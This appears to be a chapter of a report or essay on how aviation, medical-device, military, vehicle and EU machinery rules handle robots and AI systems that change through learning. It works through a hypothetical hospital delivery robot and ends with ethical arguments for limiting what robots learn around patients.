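A safety case can also count the same protection twice. If the filter and the supervisor each independently miss one hazard in 100, they will both miss only one in 10,000. But if the supervisor watches through the filter's camera, and that camera fails to show one hazard in 500, they will both miss at least one in 500. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which had protection against earthquakes, floods and power cuts. In 2011 a single earthquake cut off the grid supply and caused a tsunami that topped the flood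 walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

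## Freezing a system or approving its changes in advance

Regulators have different rules for changing a system after it has passed its tests. European aviation guidance covers systems that use machine learning during development and then stay fixed in service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. The US Defense Department requires new tests when a weapon changes. None of these rules covers an ordinary hospital delivery robot, which isn't an aircraft or a weapon and is a medical device only if it helps diagnose or treat someone. But any of them could serve as a model for regulating such robots.

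### Frozen models in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out what it expects of machine learning in a concept paper, now in its second issue. The paper covers systems that assist a person, such as one that finds the runway in a camera image, and systems that share a task with a person. It includes models that learn offline and are frozen at approval, but not models that keep learning in operation. A company that wants to fly a system that learns in the air therefore has no agreed way to show that the system is safe, although the exclusion isn't a permanent ban.

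The main reason is that aviation authorities certify a particular design, and each aircraft has to match it. The authority or an approved organisation has to accept any change the designer makes. Suppose an airline has 200 aircraft with the runway finder, and each copy learns from its own landings. After a month the airline would have 200 different runway finders, none of which the authority has approved.

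Fixing the version is even more important for neural networks. Inspectors can't trace a requirement to particular weights, and the usual measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised is almost useless, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test can reach 100 per cent. The evidence therefore has to come from the training data, the training process and tests of the finished network, and the test results apply only to the weights that were tested.

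Even a frozen network can change before it reaches the aircraft. Developers usually train it on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller computer on board, for example by rounding the weights. If a runway detector accepts anything scored above 50 per cent, a runway that scored 50.1 per cent before the conversion might score 49.9 per cent afterwards and be rejected. Testers therefore have to examine the converted network that will fly.

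The manufacturer can still retrain the network on the ground, but each new version needs approval. If an airport repaints its runway in a way that confuses the current version, the airline may have to tell pilots not to rely on it there until a retrained version is approved.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being prepared. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the separate branches of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).

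Industry has been writing a matching standard since 2019 through SAE International and EUROCAE, which develop technical standards for aviation. The standard also deals with models that finish learning before they enter service. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation authority, gives June 2026 as the target for publication. The work programme on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a target date of June 2027 for a separate report on reinforcement learning and what the standard lacks for it.

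Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of inspection, even if the policy is frozen before release. In supervised learning, an inspector can check whether a fixed set of examples is accurate and representative. A policy that learns by trial and error produces its own examples, so the inspector has to examine the simulator and the reward instead.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

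Makers of medical devices have a similar problem. A program that looks for tumours in scans may need retraining when hospitals buy new scanners, and applying again for every significant change would be slow. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application for the device. If the agency authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains.

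The agency completed its guidance in December 2024, and the current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The final text applies to AI in general, where the draft covered only machine learning, a change that Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, considers the most noteworthy. A plan has three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make and the reasons for them. It also states whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will receive the same change.
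2. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The manufacturer has to set the pass marks in advance.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

The manufacturer also has to document what it does. Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications* notes that the final guidance added a section on version control. This matters because a doctor who reports an error needs to know which version of the software made it.

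Under advance approval, the guidance allows a policy to change automatically, but each change still has to follow the protocol. AgiBot's trial robots received a new policy within seconds or tens of seconds, so under such a plan their developers would have needed safety tests that finished just as quickly.

### A change plan for the hospital robot

Suppose the hospital's regulator adopted the FDA's approach for delivery robots. The robots pass people at 0.4 m/s and leave a gap of 80 centimetres. After a few months of recordings, the manufacturer expects to be able to train them to pass at 0.6 m/s, or to leave only 60 centimetres in the older, narrower corridors. The manufacturer would list both changes in the description, along with what stays the same, including the safety filter, the overall speed limit and the list of wards.

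The protocol might require 2,000 recorded passes for each update, at least 200 of them with people on crutches. The manufacturer would keep a fifth of the recordings for testing, repeat all the old tests, and stage new passes in the closed test area. It could release the update only if the robot touched nobody and did at least as well as before with each group of patients, including those on crutches. Five robots would then run it for a week before the others received it.

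The impact assessment has to consider somebody stumbling towards the robot. If the robot brakes at 1 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it needs 0.2 + *v* seconds to stop from a speed of *v* m/s. A patient who stumbles at 1 m/s covers the 80 centimetres in 0.8 seconds.

| Version | Time the robot needs to stop | Time before the patient reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 s | 0.8 s |
| Faster passing | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
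| Narrower gap | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Both changes | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |

The robot stops just in time with either change alone, but with both it is still moving at 0.2 m/s when the patient reaches it. A manufacturer that tested the changes separately could miss this, so the assessment has to cover combinations. The plan should allow only one of the changes in any corridor and leave some margin, because stopping just in time requires perfect brakes.

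Many other changes would fall outside the plan:

| Proposed change | Why the plan does not cover it |
|---|---|
| Passing people at 0.9 m/s | The plan stops at 0.6 m/s, and so do its tests |
| Working on the children's ward | The recordings and tests concern adults |
| Carrying patients as well as linen | This gives the robot a new purpose |
| Replacing the distance sensor | The plan covers retraining, not new hardware |
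| Loosening the safety filter | The plan relies on the filter to control the other risks |
| Learning from each pass as it happens | Nobody would test each new policy before a patient met it |

If an update described in the plan failed a test, the manufacturer couldn't use it. The manufacturer also couldn't lower the pass mark afterwards, even if the robot had improved on average.

Nobody could name a test that would cover every result of a change as broad as "improve navigation using data from customers". If the regulator approved a plan containing such a change, it would be relying on the manufacturer's future judgement, which the plan is supposed to make unnecessary.

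### Retesting weapons after a change

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and some less independent ones. It excludes unarmed machines, so it wouldn't apply to a delivery robot, even one in a military hospital.

The directive requires a weapon to first go through realistic operational tests, including an analysis of unexpected behaviour. After that, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate testing to make sure that critical safety features haven't deteriorated. The directive doesn't name machine learning, but a change in a network's weights is a change to the system on any ordinary reading. It would be odd to require a test for a programmer's new line of code but not for a learned change with the same effect.

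The detailed procedure suits conventional software better than learned behaviour. Testers have to look for new *operating states*, the conditions the weapon can be in, and test each one. If the possible moves between states change, the whole system may need another operational test. Suppose a hypothetical gun can search, track, wait for permission or fire, and retraining makes it mistake tractors for armoured vehicles. Its four states and the possible moves between them haven't changed, but it now starts tracking farmers. A tester who only compared lists of states would find nothing new, so tests of a learned change have to examine what triggers each move.

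Some changes also need approval from senior officials. Three officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. A later version needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval doesn't cover it. Some defensive systems are exempt, including supervised ones that protect bases and ships by shooting at incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules.

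Small learned changes could still add up without triggering a review. The directive partly deals with this by requiring monitoring that shows when further tests are necessary. It also calls for comparing a modified weapon with what officials originally approved, though someone still has to make that comparison. In practice, a commander who obeyed the testing rule would have to freeze the weapon between tests.

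The directive also requires that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly. Testers have to confirm that the weapon's algorithms can adapt to new data, and before its release officials have to check that engineers could correct unintended behaviour in time. An enemy will look for weaknesses in a frozen system and exploit them repeatedly, a threat that an aircraft landing on a runway doesn't face. But engineers who have to respond quickly have less time for the retesting that the directive also requires.

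Recent policy has put more weight on speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo signed on 28 September 2026 bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of an anti-drone system for the same use, unless a "material change creates new risk". That is sensible for identical equipment, but if a system has been retrained, it may take a test to find out whether the change was material.

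Monitoring may be a weak point too. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office asked ten officials about ten military AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after release. The sample is small, as the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The survey also concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not compliance with Directive 3000.09. Still, officials who don't know whether anyone will monitor a system can't be sure that someone will notice when it needs retesting.

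The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and the January 2023 text appears to be the latest the department has made public.

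China has objected to some learning weapons in principle. In a 2018 position paper for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, it listed five characteristics of the weapons that concerned it. One was "evolution", meaning that a device learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect. In 2022 China used the same five characteristics to describe the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable and wanted to prohibit.

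The other four characteristics are that the weapon is lethal, it acts without any human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, and it kills indiscriminately. If a weapon must have all five to be prohibited, a learning weapon with an off switch would be allowed. The ban would also cover very few weapons that anyone wants to build, because an army would have little use for one that it couldn't stop and that didn't distinguish between targets. "Beyond human expectations" is also hard to test, because a developer could claim to have expected almost anything.

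Still, the definition in China's paper explicitly includes the unpredictability of learning as part of what makes a weapon unacceptable. The American Directive 3000.09 leaves that danger implicit. It treats a learned change like any other change, and the test is whether the weapon is still safe.

### Software changes in self-driving vehicles

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Draft regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other text is a global technical regulation, which countries have to adopt into their own law before it takes effect there.

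Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months. If adopted, it would take effect immediately, at the end of January 2027, except in countries that objected or chose to delay applying it.

Both texts depend less on fixed tests than vehicle rules usually do. Japan's representative told the forum that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The global text also requires virtual, track and real-world testing, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

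A safety case suits software that changes often, because the manufacturer can revise only the part that an update affects. If an update improves how a car recognises cyclists at night, the evidence about its brakes remains valid, but the manufacturer needs new evidence about cyclists and has to check that the car still recognises pedestrians. But the manufacturer writes the safety case, and an authority without enough experts may have trouble finding gaps in the argument.

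UN Regulation 156, an older rule, already covers software updates in general in many countries. The manufacturer must keep track of software versions and work out whether an update affects anything that an authority has approved. If it does, the authority has to extend the approval or grant a new one. This is close to the aviation model, except that the manufacturer makes the first judgement about each update.

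Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version. If cars adjusted their driving policies after every journey, the manufacturer would have no package to assess, and soon no two cars would run the same version. The safety-case approach of Regulation 185 would not by itself rule out such cars, but the manufacturer would need an argument that covered every policy they might learn. Monitoring would reveal a bad policy only after a car had driven with it.

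### Weighing the options

| | Freezing | Advance approval | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| When someone checks the change | Before a new version replaces the frozen one | Partly in the plan, partly just before release | After the change, ideally before further use |
| Earlier test evidence | Remains valid while conditions stay the same | Remains valid where the plan limits the change | Has to be renewed where behaviour has changed |
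| A known error | Stays until the regulator approves a new version | Can be corrected quickly if the plan covers it | Can be corrected once the tests are finished |
| Main weakness | The surroundings can change | Nobody foresees every change | Someone has to notice the change and choose the right tests |

Freezing a system can lead to deaths or injuries if the frozen policy has a known fault, even though freezing is often described as the cautious choice. Suppose the hospital's robots cause one harmful event in 20,000 hours because of such a fault, and a new application takes six months. The fleet of 100 works 16,800 hours a week, so it will cause about 22 harmful events while the manufacturer waits. If a change plan shortens the wait to three weeks, the fleet will cause about 2.5.

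The quicker route may let a new fault through. Suppose the chance of this is 5 per cent, the new fault causes one harmful event in 1,000 hours, and staff take a week to find it. That adds 0.05 × 16.8, or about 0.8 events on average, bringing the total to about 3.4. The change plan is still much better than waiting. But if the original error causes fewer than about one event in 460,000 hours, the risk of the new fault outweighs the gain, and the manufacturer should wait for the full review (assuming that the review would catch the fault). Advance approval therefore best suits fixes for serious, well-understood errors and is poorly suited to small improvements in speed.

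The hospital can also take the robots off the affected wards in the meantime. This prevents nearly all of the harm under any of the approaches, but nurses then have to fetch the linen themselves. A regulator that insists on freezing should at least make sure that somebody has the authority to order the robots' removal.

Advance approval helps least with situations nobody foresaw. Suppose patients begin to use knee scooters, and the robot mistakes them for porters with trolleys. A plan written before the scooters arrived would not mention them, so the manufacturer would have to apply again, as it would with a frozen policy. A plan can reduce this problem by describing the kind of change instead of the particular object, for example "recognise new walking aids, with the speed limit unchanged". But the broader the description, the less the regulator knows about what it has approved.

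For most delivery robots, the best arrangement is probably a policy that stays frozen between updates, with a change plan for repairs the manufacturer can foresee and full retesting for all other changes. This sacrifices little, because most robots already learn through separate updates.

These approaches leave out robots that learn on the job, since each needs an identifiable version that someone can test. One way to accommodate such robots is to freeze the network, as the researchers did with the humanoid on the treadmill, and let the robot adjust only a few numbers within limits. For example, it could learn how slippery each floor is, on a scale from dry to soaking wet. Testers could then try the whole range in advance, so they would already have examined whatever the robot learned.

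This works only while the list of numbers is short, because the combinations multiply as they do with conditions in a hospital. Testing every combination of three values for each of ten numbers would take 41 days at a minute per combination, and a fault could still lie between the tested values.

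## European rules for machines that change their behaviour

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers to keep a robot's learning within limits they have set in advance. It replaces a directive from 2006. In the recitals of the signed text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the legislators explained that newer machines can learn to perform new actions and that the old directive did not deal fully with the risks of such technology.

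The Regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, which would include the hospital delivery robot. It excludes weapons, aircraft, most road vehicles, many household appliances and machines built specially for temporary use in research laboratories. A manufacturer can therefore let a research prototype learn by falling over in a laboratory without meeting these rules, but a robot used on a ward has to comply. Dealers can keep selling robots that reached the EU market under the old rules before 20 January 2027.

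Annex III of the Regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements, which mostly describe a result and leave the engineering method open. Manufacturers can follow harmonised standards, European standards the European Commission has listed for this purpose. A machine that meets one is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, the first decision listing standards under the new Regulation was still to come in April 2026.

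### What the manufacturer has to foresee

Before selling a robot, its manufacturer must assess the risks, including foreseeable hazards from "an intended evolution" of the robot's behaviour after the sale. If the delivery robot is supposed to learn quicker routes, the manufacturer has to consider that the robot may start using a corridor full of patients on crutches. According to the recitals, the assessment should also address software updates that the manufacturer expects to release.

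Manufacturers could use the word "intended" as an excuse, but a weak one. The manufacturer of Matthias's robot dog might claim that the gallop was not an intended evolution, because nobody intended the dog to gallop into a child. But the manufacturer did intend the dog to change its gait to improve its performance, and galloping is a foreseeable result. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to identify a machine's hazards in general, which further weakens the excuse.

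Some requirements concern the people around the robot. Designers must avoid monitoring tasks that require long periods of concentration, so a manufacturer could hardly rely on a nurse watching the robot closely for a whole shift. Where relevant, a self-evolving robot must respond to people appropriately and tell its operators what it is going to do and why. Explaining its reasons will be difficult for a robot that runs on a large neural network, because even its developers may not know why it chose an action.

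The Regulation defines operators as the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. A patient is not an operator and has no right to an explanation under this rule. However, another requirement covers machines that share a space with people, and it mentions psychological stress as well as dangerous contact. A delivery robot that always brakes in time, but only at the last moment, might fail to meet it.

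### Changes to safety settings during the learning phase

The most important clause for learning robots is in section 1.2.1 of Annex III, and it applies to every control system. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this "could lead to hazardous situations", and the ban expressly includes the learning phase.

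The clause appears twice in the section, with slightly different wording. In the first version, "generated by the machinery" could refer to either the rules or the modifications. A strict reader might conclude that the clause forbids a robot from making potentially dangerous changes to rules it has learned, but doesn't cover rules written by a programmer. The second version has a comma before "generated", which makes it clear that the phrase refers to the modifications, so the clause applies no matter who wrote the original rule.

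For the delivery robot, the manufacturer would have to fix values such as the top speed, the braking distance that the safety filter assumes and the smallest permitted gap. In the earlier example of a change plan, the robot could stop in time if it passed people faster or more closely, but not if it did both. The control system would have to prevent that combination, whether the robot learned it or a porter entered it on the control panel.

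A sensible reading of "could" is that the robot may learn freely within limits that the risk assessment has shown to be safe. Read literally, the word might prohibit all learning in operation, because almost any change to a neural network could conceivably cause an accident. That can't be the intention, since the same section contains special rules for machines whose behaviour evolves. Under Annex III, if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet every objective fully, the design has to come as close as possible.

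Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, and the machine must protect software and data that are critical to its compliance. If a robot learns from demonstrations at work, the recordings of those demonstrations arguably count as critical data. A manufacturer should foresee, for example, that an attacker could plant ten examples of speeding at one doorway.

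### Task limits, records and correction

Section 1.2.1 contains three further duties for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed for varying levels of autonomy:

1. They must not make the machine perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space".
2. Where software ensures a safety function, they must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions after the machine goes on sale. The data must be kept for one year.
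3. It must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine "in order to maintain its inherent safety".

The first duty would stop the delivery robot from taking a shortcut through the children's ward, even if it had learned that the shortcut saves time. The duty does little to control how the robot behaves inside its permitted area. A robot taking linen to an approved ward is still within its task and movement space when it squeezes past a patient in an approved corridor, so the manufacturer has to prevent the close pass under the other requirements. The limit is also weaker for general-purpose robots, because a task like "help around the house" rules out almost nothing, unlike "deliver linen to these six wards".

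The duty to keep records does not specify how much detail to store. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes about 315 million a year. If the safety software stores 100 bytes about each, a year's records take up only 32 gigabytes. Adding a 100-kilobyte camera image for each decision raises that to 32 terabytes, or about 3,200 terabytes for the fleet of 100. Manufacturers will probably keep images only from unusual moments, so somebody has to decide in advance what counts as unusual.

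A separate rule requires a log of interventions and new versions of the safety software, covering the five years after each upload. This is easy with monthly updates. If the safety software itself learned and the manufacturer released a new version every 30 seconds, as with the fastest fleet learning, the log would contain more than a million versions a year. A list of version numbers might satisfy the rule, but an investigator would need the versions themselves. If each version contained three billion adjustable numbers at two bytes each, a year's versions would take up more than 6,000 terabytes.

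Both kinds of record exist only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with Annex III. If a patient sues for compensation two years after an accident, the manufacturer may therefore have lawfully deleted the data on the safety software's decisions.

The third duty requires more than an off switch if the robot is to stay in use. The manufacturer must be able to restore an older policy or tighten a limit even if the hospital's network is down. Restoring an older policy may not be enough, because the robot could relearn the same bad habit, as the robot dog would.

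### When an outside body has to assess the robot

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. Part A of Annex I lists exceptions, including systems that ensure a safety function and have self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, whether they are sold separately as safety components or built into a machine. For these, the manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. The reason given in the recitals is that such systems depend on data, are opaque, and act with some autonomy.

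A robot can learn a lot without falling into either category. If the delivery robot has a learned driving policy and a hand-written safety filter, the learning part arguably doesn't ensure a safety function, and the manufacturer could then assess the robot without an outside body. But if the robot relies on a learned recovery policy to keep it away from people, and that policy keeps learning while the robot works, an outside body has to assess the recovery system.

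This encourages manufacturers to keep learning and safety separate, which is usually good engineering. But a policy outside the safety system can still make the robot more dangerous. Suppose the filter fails once in every 100,000 times it has to prevent a collision. If it has to intervene once an hour, the robot will hit somebody about once in 100,000 hours. If the policy learns to drive more aggressively and the filter has to intervene 20 times an hour, that rises to about once in 5,000 hours, even though the filter hasn't changed. Assessing the filter alone would not reveal this increase, so the manufacturer's own risk assessment has to limit how often the policy may depend on the filter.

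Where assessment by an outside organisation (a notified body) is compulsory, the manufacturer can choose among three procedures. The notified body can examine the type, after which the manufacturer ensures that each unit matches it. Alternatively, it can approve the manufacturer's quality system or verify each unit. Type examination suits a learning safety system poorly because the system may soon differ from the version examined. Approval of the quality system seems more suitable because the notified body can look at how the manufacturer trains, tests and releases new versions.

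A later change can require a new assessment if it is a *substantial modification*. The Regulation defines this as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also make certain new protective measures necessary, such as guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system. A learned change will rarely meet all these conditions. For example, a robot that gradually learned to pass people too closely would be more dangerous, but retraining might correct this without a new guard or device. In that case, the manufacturer would still have to correct the robot's behaviour, but the change would not require a new assessment.

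A hospital that retrained its own robots in a way that met the conditions would take on the manufacturer's duties for those robots. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

### Whether a frozen policy is "self-evolving"

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers a safety system that keeps learning while in use, but lawyers and engineers disagree about whether it covers a neural network that stopped learning before release. This matters because most robots run policies that don't change after release.

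Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a broad reading of self-evolving behaviour. It argues that these systems are unpredictable because of how they were trained, whether or not they keep learning after release. In its view, the evolution took place during training and appears in operation. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* calls this a "capability-based approach", under which a system with fixed parameters may count if its developers trained it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain from a reading that sends more products to outside assessors, though that doesn't make the reading wrong.

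The purpose of the rules gives it some support. Two of the characteristics that worried the legislators, dependence on data and opacity, are as pronounced in a frozen network as in one that is still learning. Freezing a network that fails to recognise people on crutches makes its failures consistent but does not make it safer.

The wording mostly suggests that a frozen policy is not self-evolving. Annex I refers to "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the word "self-evolving" would be unnecessary if it applied to every trained network. The duty to foresee an intended evolution also concerns changes after the machine goes on sale, and a frozen policy doesn't change then.

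Recital 55 is the closest the legislators came to an answer. It excludes software from the rules on outside assessment if the software is "incapable of learning or evolving" and was programmed only to carry out particular automated functions. This clearly excludes hand-written software. A frozen network seems to meet the first condition, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense.

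The narrow reading is more convincing, because behaviour that stays the same is not evolving in any ordinary sense. But it leaves some awkward cases. In AgiBot's trial, each robot's policy was fixed between updates, yet the system as a whole was evolving by itself. A model that picks up a new task from a few demonstrations without changing its weights is also capable of learning, so recital 55 would not exclude it.

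The practical difference is smaller for some components. Part B of Annex I lists devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. The Machinery Expert Group confirmed that manufacturers may assess these themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Until such a standard covers neural networks, a frozen network sold as a person detector will need outside assessment on either reading. The dispute matters most for detection systems that a robot manufacturer builds into its own machine, because Part B doesn't mention them.

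The Commission has not settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from a company that sells compliance software, the Machinery Expert Group approved the first four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026. One of them covers section 1.2.1, but only the parts on outside influences and the log of software versions. By October, the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. Even the finished guide will not be legally binding. A manufacturer that wants to sell a robot with a frozen safety network in January 2027 would be wise to ask a notified body first, since a wrong guess could take the robot off the market.

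### Why machinery moved out of the AI Act's direct requirements

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including some safety components of products. The Act originally listed machinery in Section A of Annex I, so these requirements would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machines. In 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved machinery to Section B. According to an explanatory memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the requirements will instead be reflected in the Machinery Regulation.

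The change took effect on 27 July 2026. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to such machines, including the rule that determines which systems are high-risk. The Commission must add the equivalent requirements to Annex III through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the European Parliament and the Council can block. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

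Two provisions of the AI Act specifically address systems that continue to learn. Article 15 requires developers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. An example would be the delivery robot that scares vulnerable patients away from a corridor and then learns from their absence that close passes are safe. Article 15 belongs to the part of the Act that the Commission has to reflect in Annex III, so an equivalent rule should follow. Until then, a machine manufacturer has to deal with feedback loops only as part of its general risk assessment.

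Under Article 43, changes to a learning system don't count as a substantial modification, and need no new assessment, if the provider described them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The FDA's change control plans are similar. The Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 43. Leaving it out may make little difference, because the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. But that definition doesn't expressly require an assessor to have seen the plan, so it protects the public less while giving manufacturers more freedom.

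The main argument for the move is that it avoids duplication. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, and that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. A small robot company would benefit from a single set of rules, but the benefit may be modest because the AI Act already let manufacturers combine its risk and quality procedures with those they had under other product laws.

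Trade unions object that the move could leave a gap in the protection of workers, partly because of its timing. The same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so there will be no gap if the Commission has its rules in place by then. But Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act under the Machinery Regulation and can extend this by another two, so the Commission has to adopt the rules by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. If it is late, or if either institution objects, no direct requirements in the AI Act will fill the gap.

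The objection is stronger for rules the Commission doesn't have to carry over, such as Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace. That rule would fit awkwardly into Annex III, which deals with how machines are designed and built. Porters could therefore lose the right to be told about a learning robot before it arrives, unless national law gives them one.

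The dispute over frozen policies also affects how far these protections extend. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a safety component is high-risk only if the law covering the product requires an outside assessment. If a frozen safety network doesn't count as self-evolving, it may be subject to neither the outside assessment nor the new requirements of 2028.

### How robot safety standards deal with learning

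Technical standards turn general legal duties into measurable ones, but robot standards deal much more with limiting a machine than with judging what it has learned. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It relies on safety functions, such as monitored limits on speed and position, that must work reliably whatever program moves the arm. A manufacturer can therefore run a learned policy within well-tested limits, but the standard provides no method for certifying the policy itself. It also doesn't cover hospital delivery robots, which aren't industrial robots.

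ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, deals with AI in safety systems more directly. It distinguishes between AI that forms part of a safety function, AI that engineers use only to develop one, and AI outside the safety function that can still affect safety. The delivery robot's driving policy would belong to the last group, because it determines how often the filter has to intervene. The report also groups technologies by whether existing safety standards are enough, additional methods can make up the difference, or no known methods can. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no binding requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to include requirements.

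Learning is harder to separate from safety in humanoid robots. A wheeled delivery robot can usually cut power to its motors and stand still, but a humanoid that cuts power falls over and may land on someone. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", so a humanoid may have to keep balancing while it stops. If it uses a learned policy to balance, that policy helps keep people safe. If the policy also keeps learning at work, the manufacturer would probably need an outside assessment of the robot's ability to stand. A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that must balance actively.

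## The ethical case for constraining learning

European law requires some limits on what a robot may learn. A hospital that buys a robot meeting those requirements still has to decide whether to let it learn among patients and how strictly to limit it.

### Consent, fairness and duty

One argument for strict limits concerns consent:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a risk of injury without their agreement unless the risk is as low as anyone can reasonably make it.
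2. A robot that learns on a ward exposes patients and visitors to such a risk, and most of them have not agreed to it.
3. Limits on speed, movement and exploration would lower the risk at a reasonable cost.
4. The hospital should therefore impose those limits or keep the robot off the ward.

Without its exception, the first premise would forbid driving past a pedestrian. Lin and colleagues illustrate why agreement matters with secondhand smoke, which they consider more objectionable than firsthand smoke, even if it is less dangerous, because the passive smoker never accepted the risk. They nevertheless conclude that armies don't need civilians' informed consent to deploy robots, since the laws of war give civilians no right to know their level of risk. A hospital can't use this excuse, because it admits patients to look after them, and telling them about the robot gives no enemy an advantage.

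A second argument is about fairness between early and later patients:

1. A learning robot makes a large share of its mistakes early.
2. The people who meet it early suffer those mistakes, and the people who meet it later benefit from what it has learned.
3. It is unfair to burden some people for the benefit of others without keeping the burden small and compensating anyone who is hurt.
4. The manufacturer should therefore limit early mistakes and pay for the harm they cause.

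The burden can be very uneven. In the earlier bandit calculation, the first 1 per cent of people the robot passed would bear about two thirds of its exploratory mistakes.

Lin and colleagues describe a related "first-generation problem," in which nobody has convincing evidence of a new machine's risk until somebody has been exposed to it. They mention a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned in South Africa in 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. They conclude that developers have a moral duty to test robots at length away from people before releasing them in stages. These precautions reduce the number of people who get hurt but can't guarantee that nobody will.

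Today's patients benefit from medicines that earlier patients tested, so perhaps it is fair for them to take a turn. That is a good reason to ask patients to let a robot learn around them, but they should be asked, as they are in drug trials. The risk also falls mainly on patients who can't move out of the robot's way, while everyone benefits from quicker deliveries.

The argument from duty concerns what manufacturers know:

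1. People who can foresee a harm and prevent it at a reasonable cost have a duty to do so.
2. Manufacturers know that learning produces errors, even if they can't say which robot will make which error.
3. They can prevent many of these errors by limiting what the robot may do.
4. They therefore have a duty to limit it.

The manufacturer's duty holds even if Matthias is right that nobody may be to blame for a particular accident, because it applies before the accident, when the manufacturer still has a choice. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, cite a code for computer professionals that likewise holds the people who design or deploy a system morally responsible for its foreseeable effects.

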